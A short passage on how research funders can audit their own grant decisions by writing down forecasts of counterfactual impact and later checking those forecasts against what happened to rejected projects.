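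A funder can limit this pressure by auditing its own decisions instead of scoring its grantees. Before each decision, it could write down how likely the project is to go ahead without the grant, who else might find the result, and what evidence would show that the theory was wrong. *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* (Wu, 2023) describes a similar pilot run by the Federation of American Scientists and the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which forecasters assessed the scientific and social value of research proposals.

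A funder can check its forecasts about the projects it rejected. Suppose it predicted that 30 percent of them would go ahead anyway, and 60 percent did. It probably also underestimated how many of the projects it funded would have gone ahead without a grant, and it can correct that estimate without asking grantees to prove that the money mattered.
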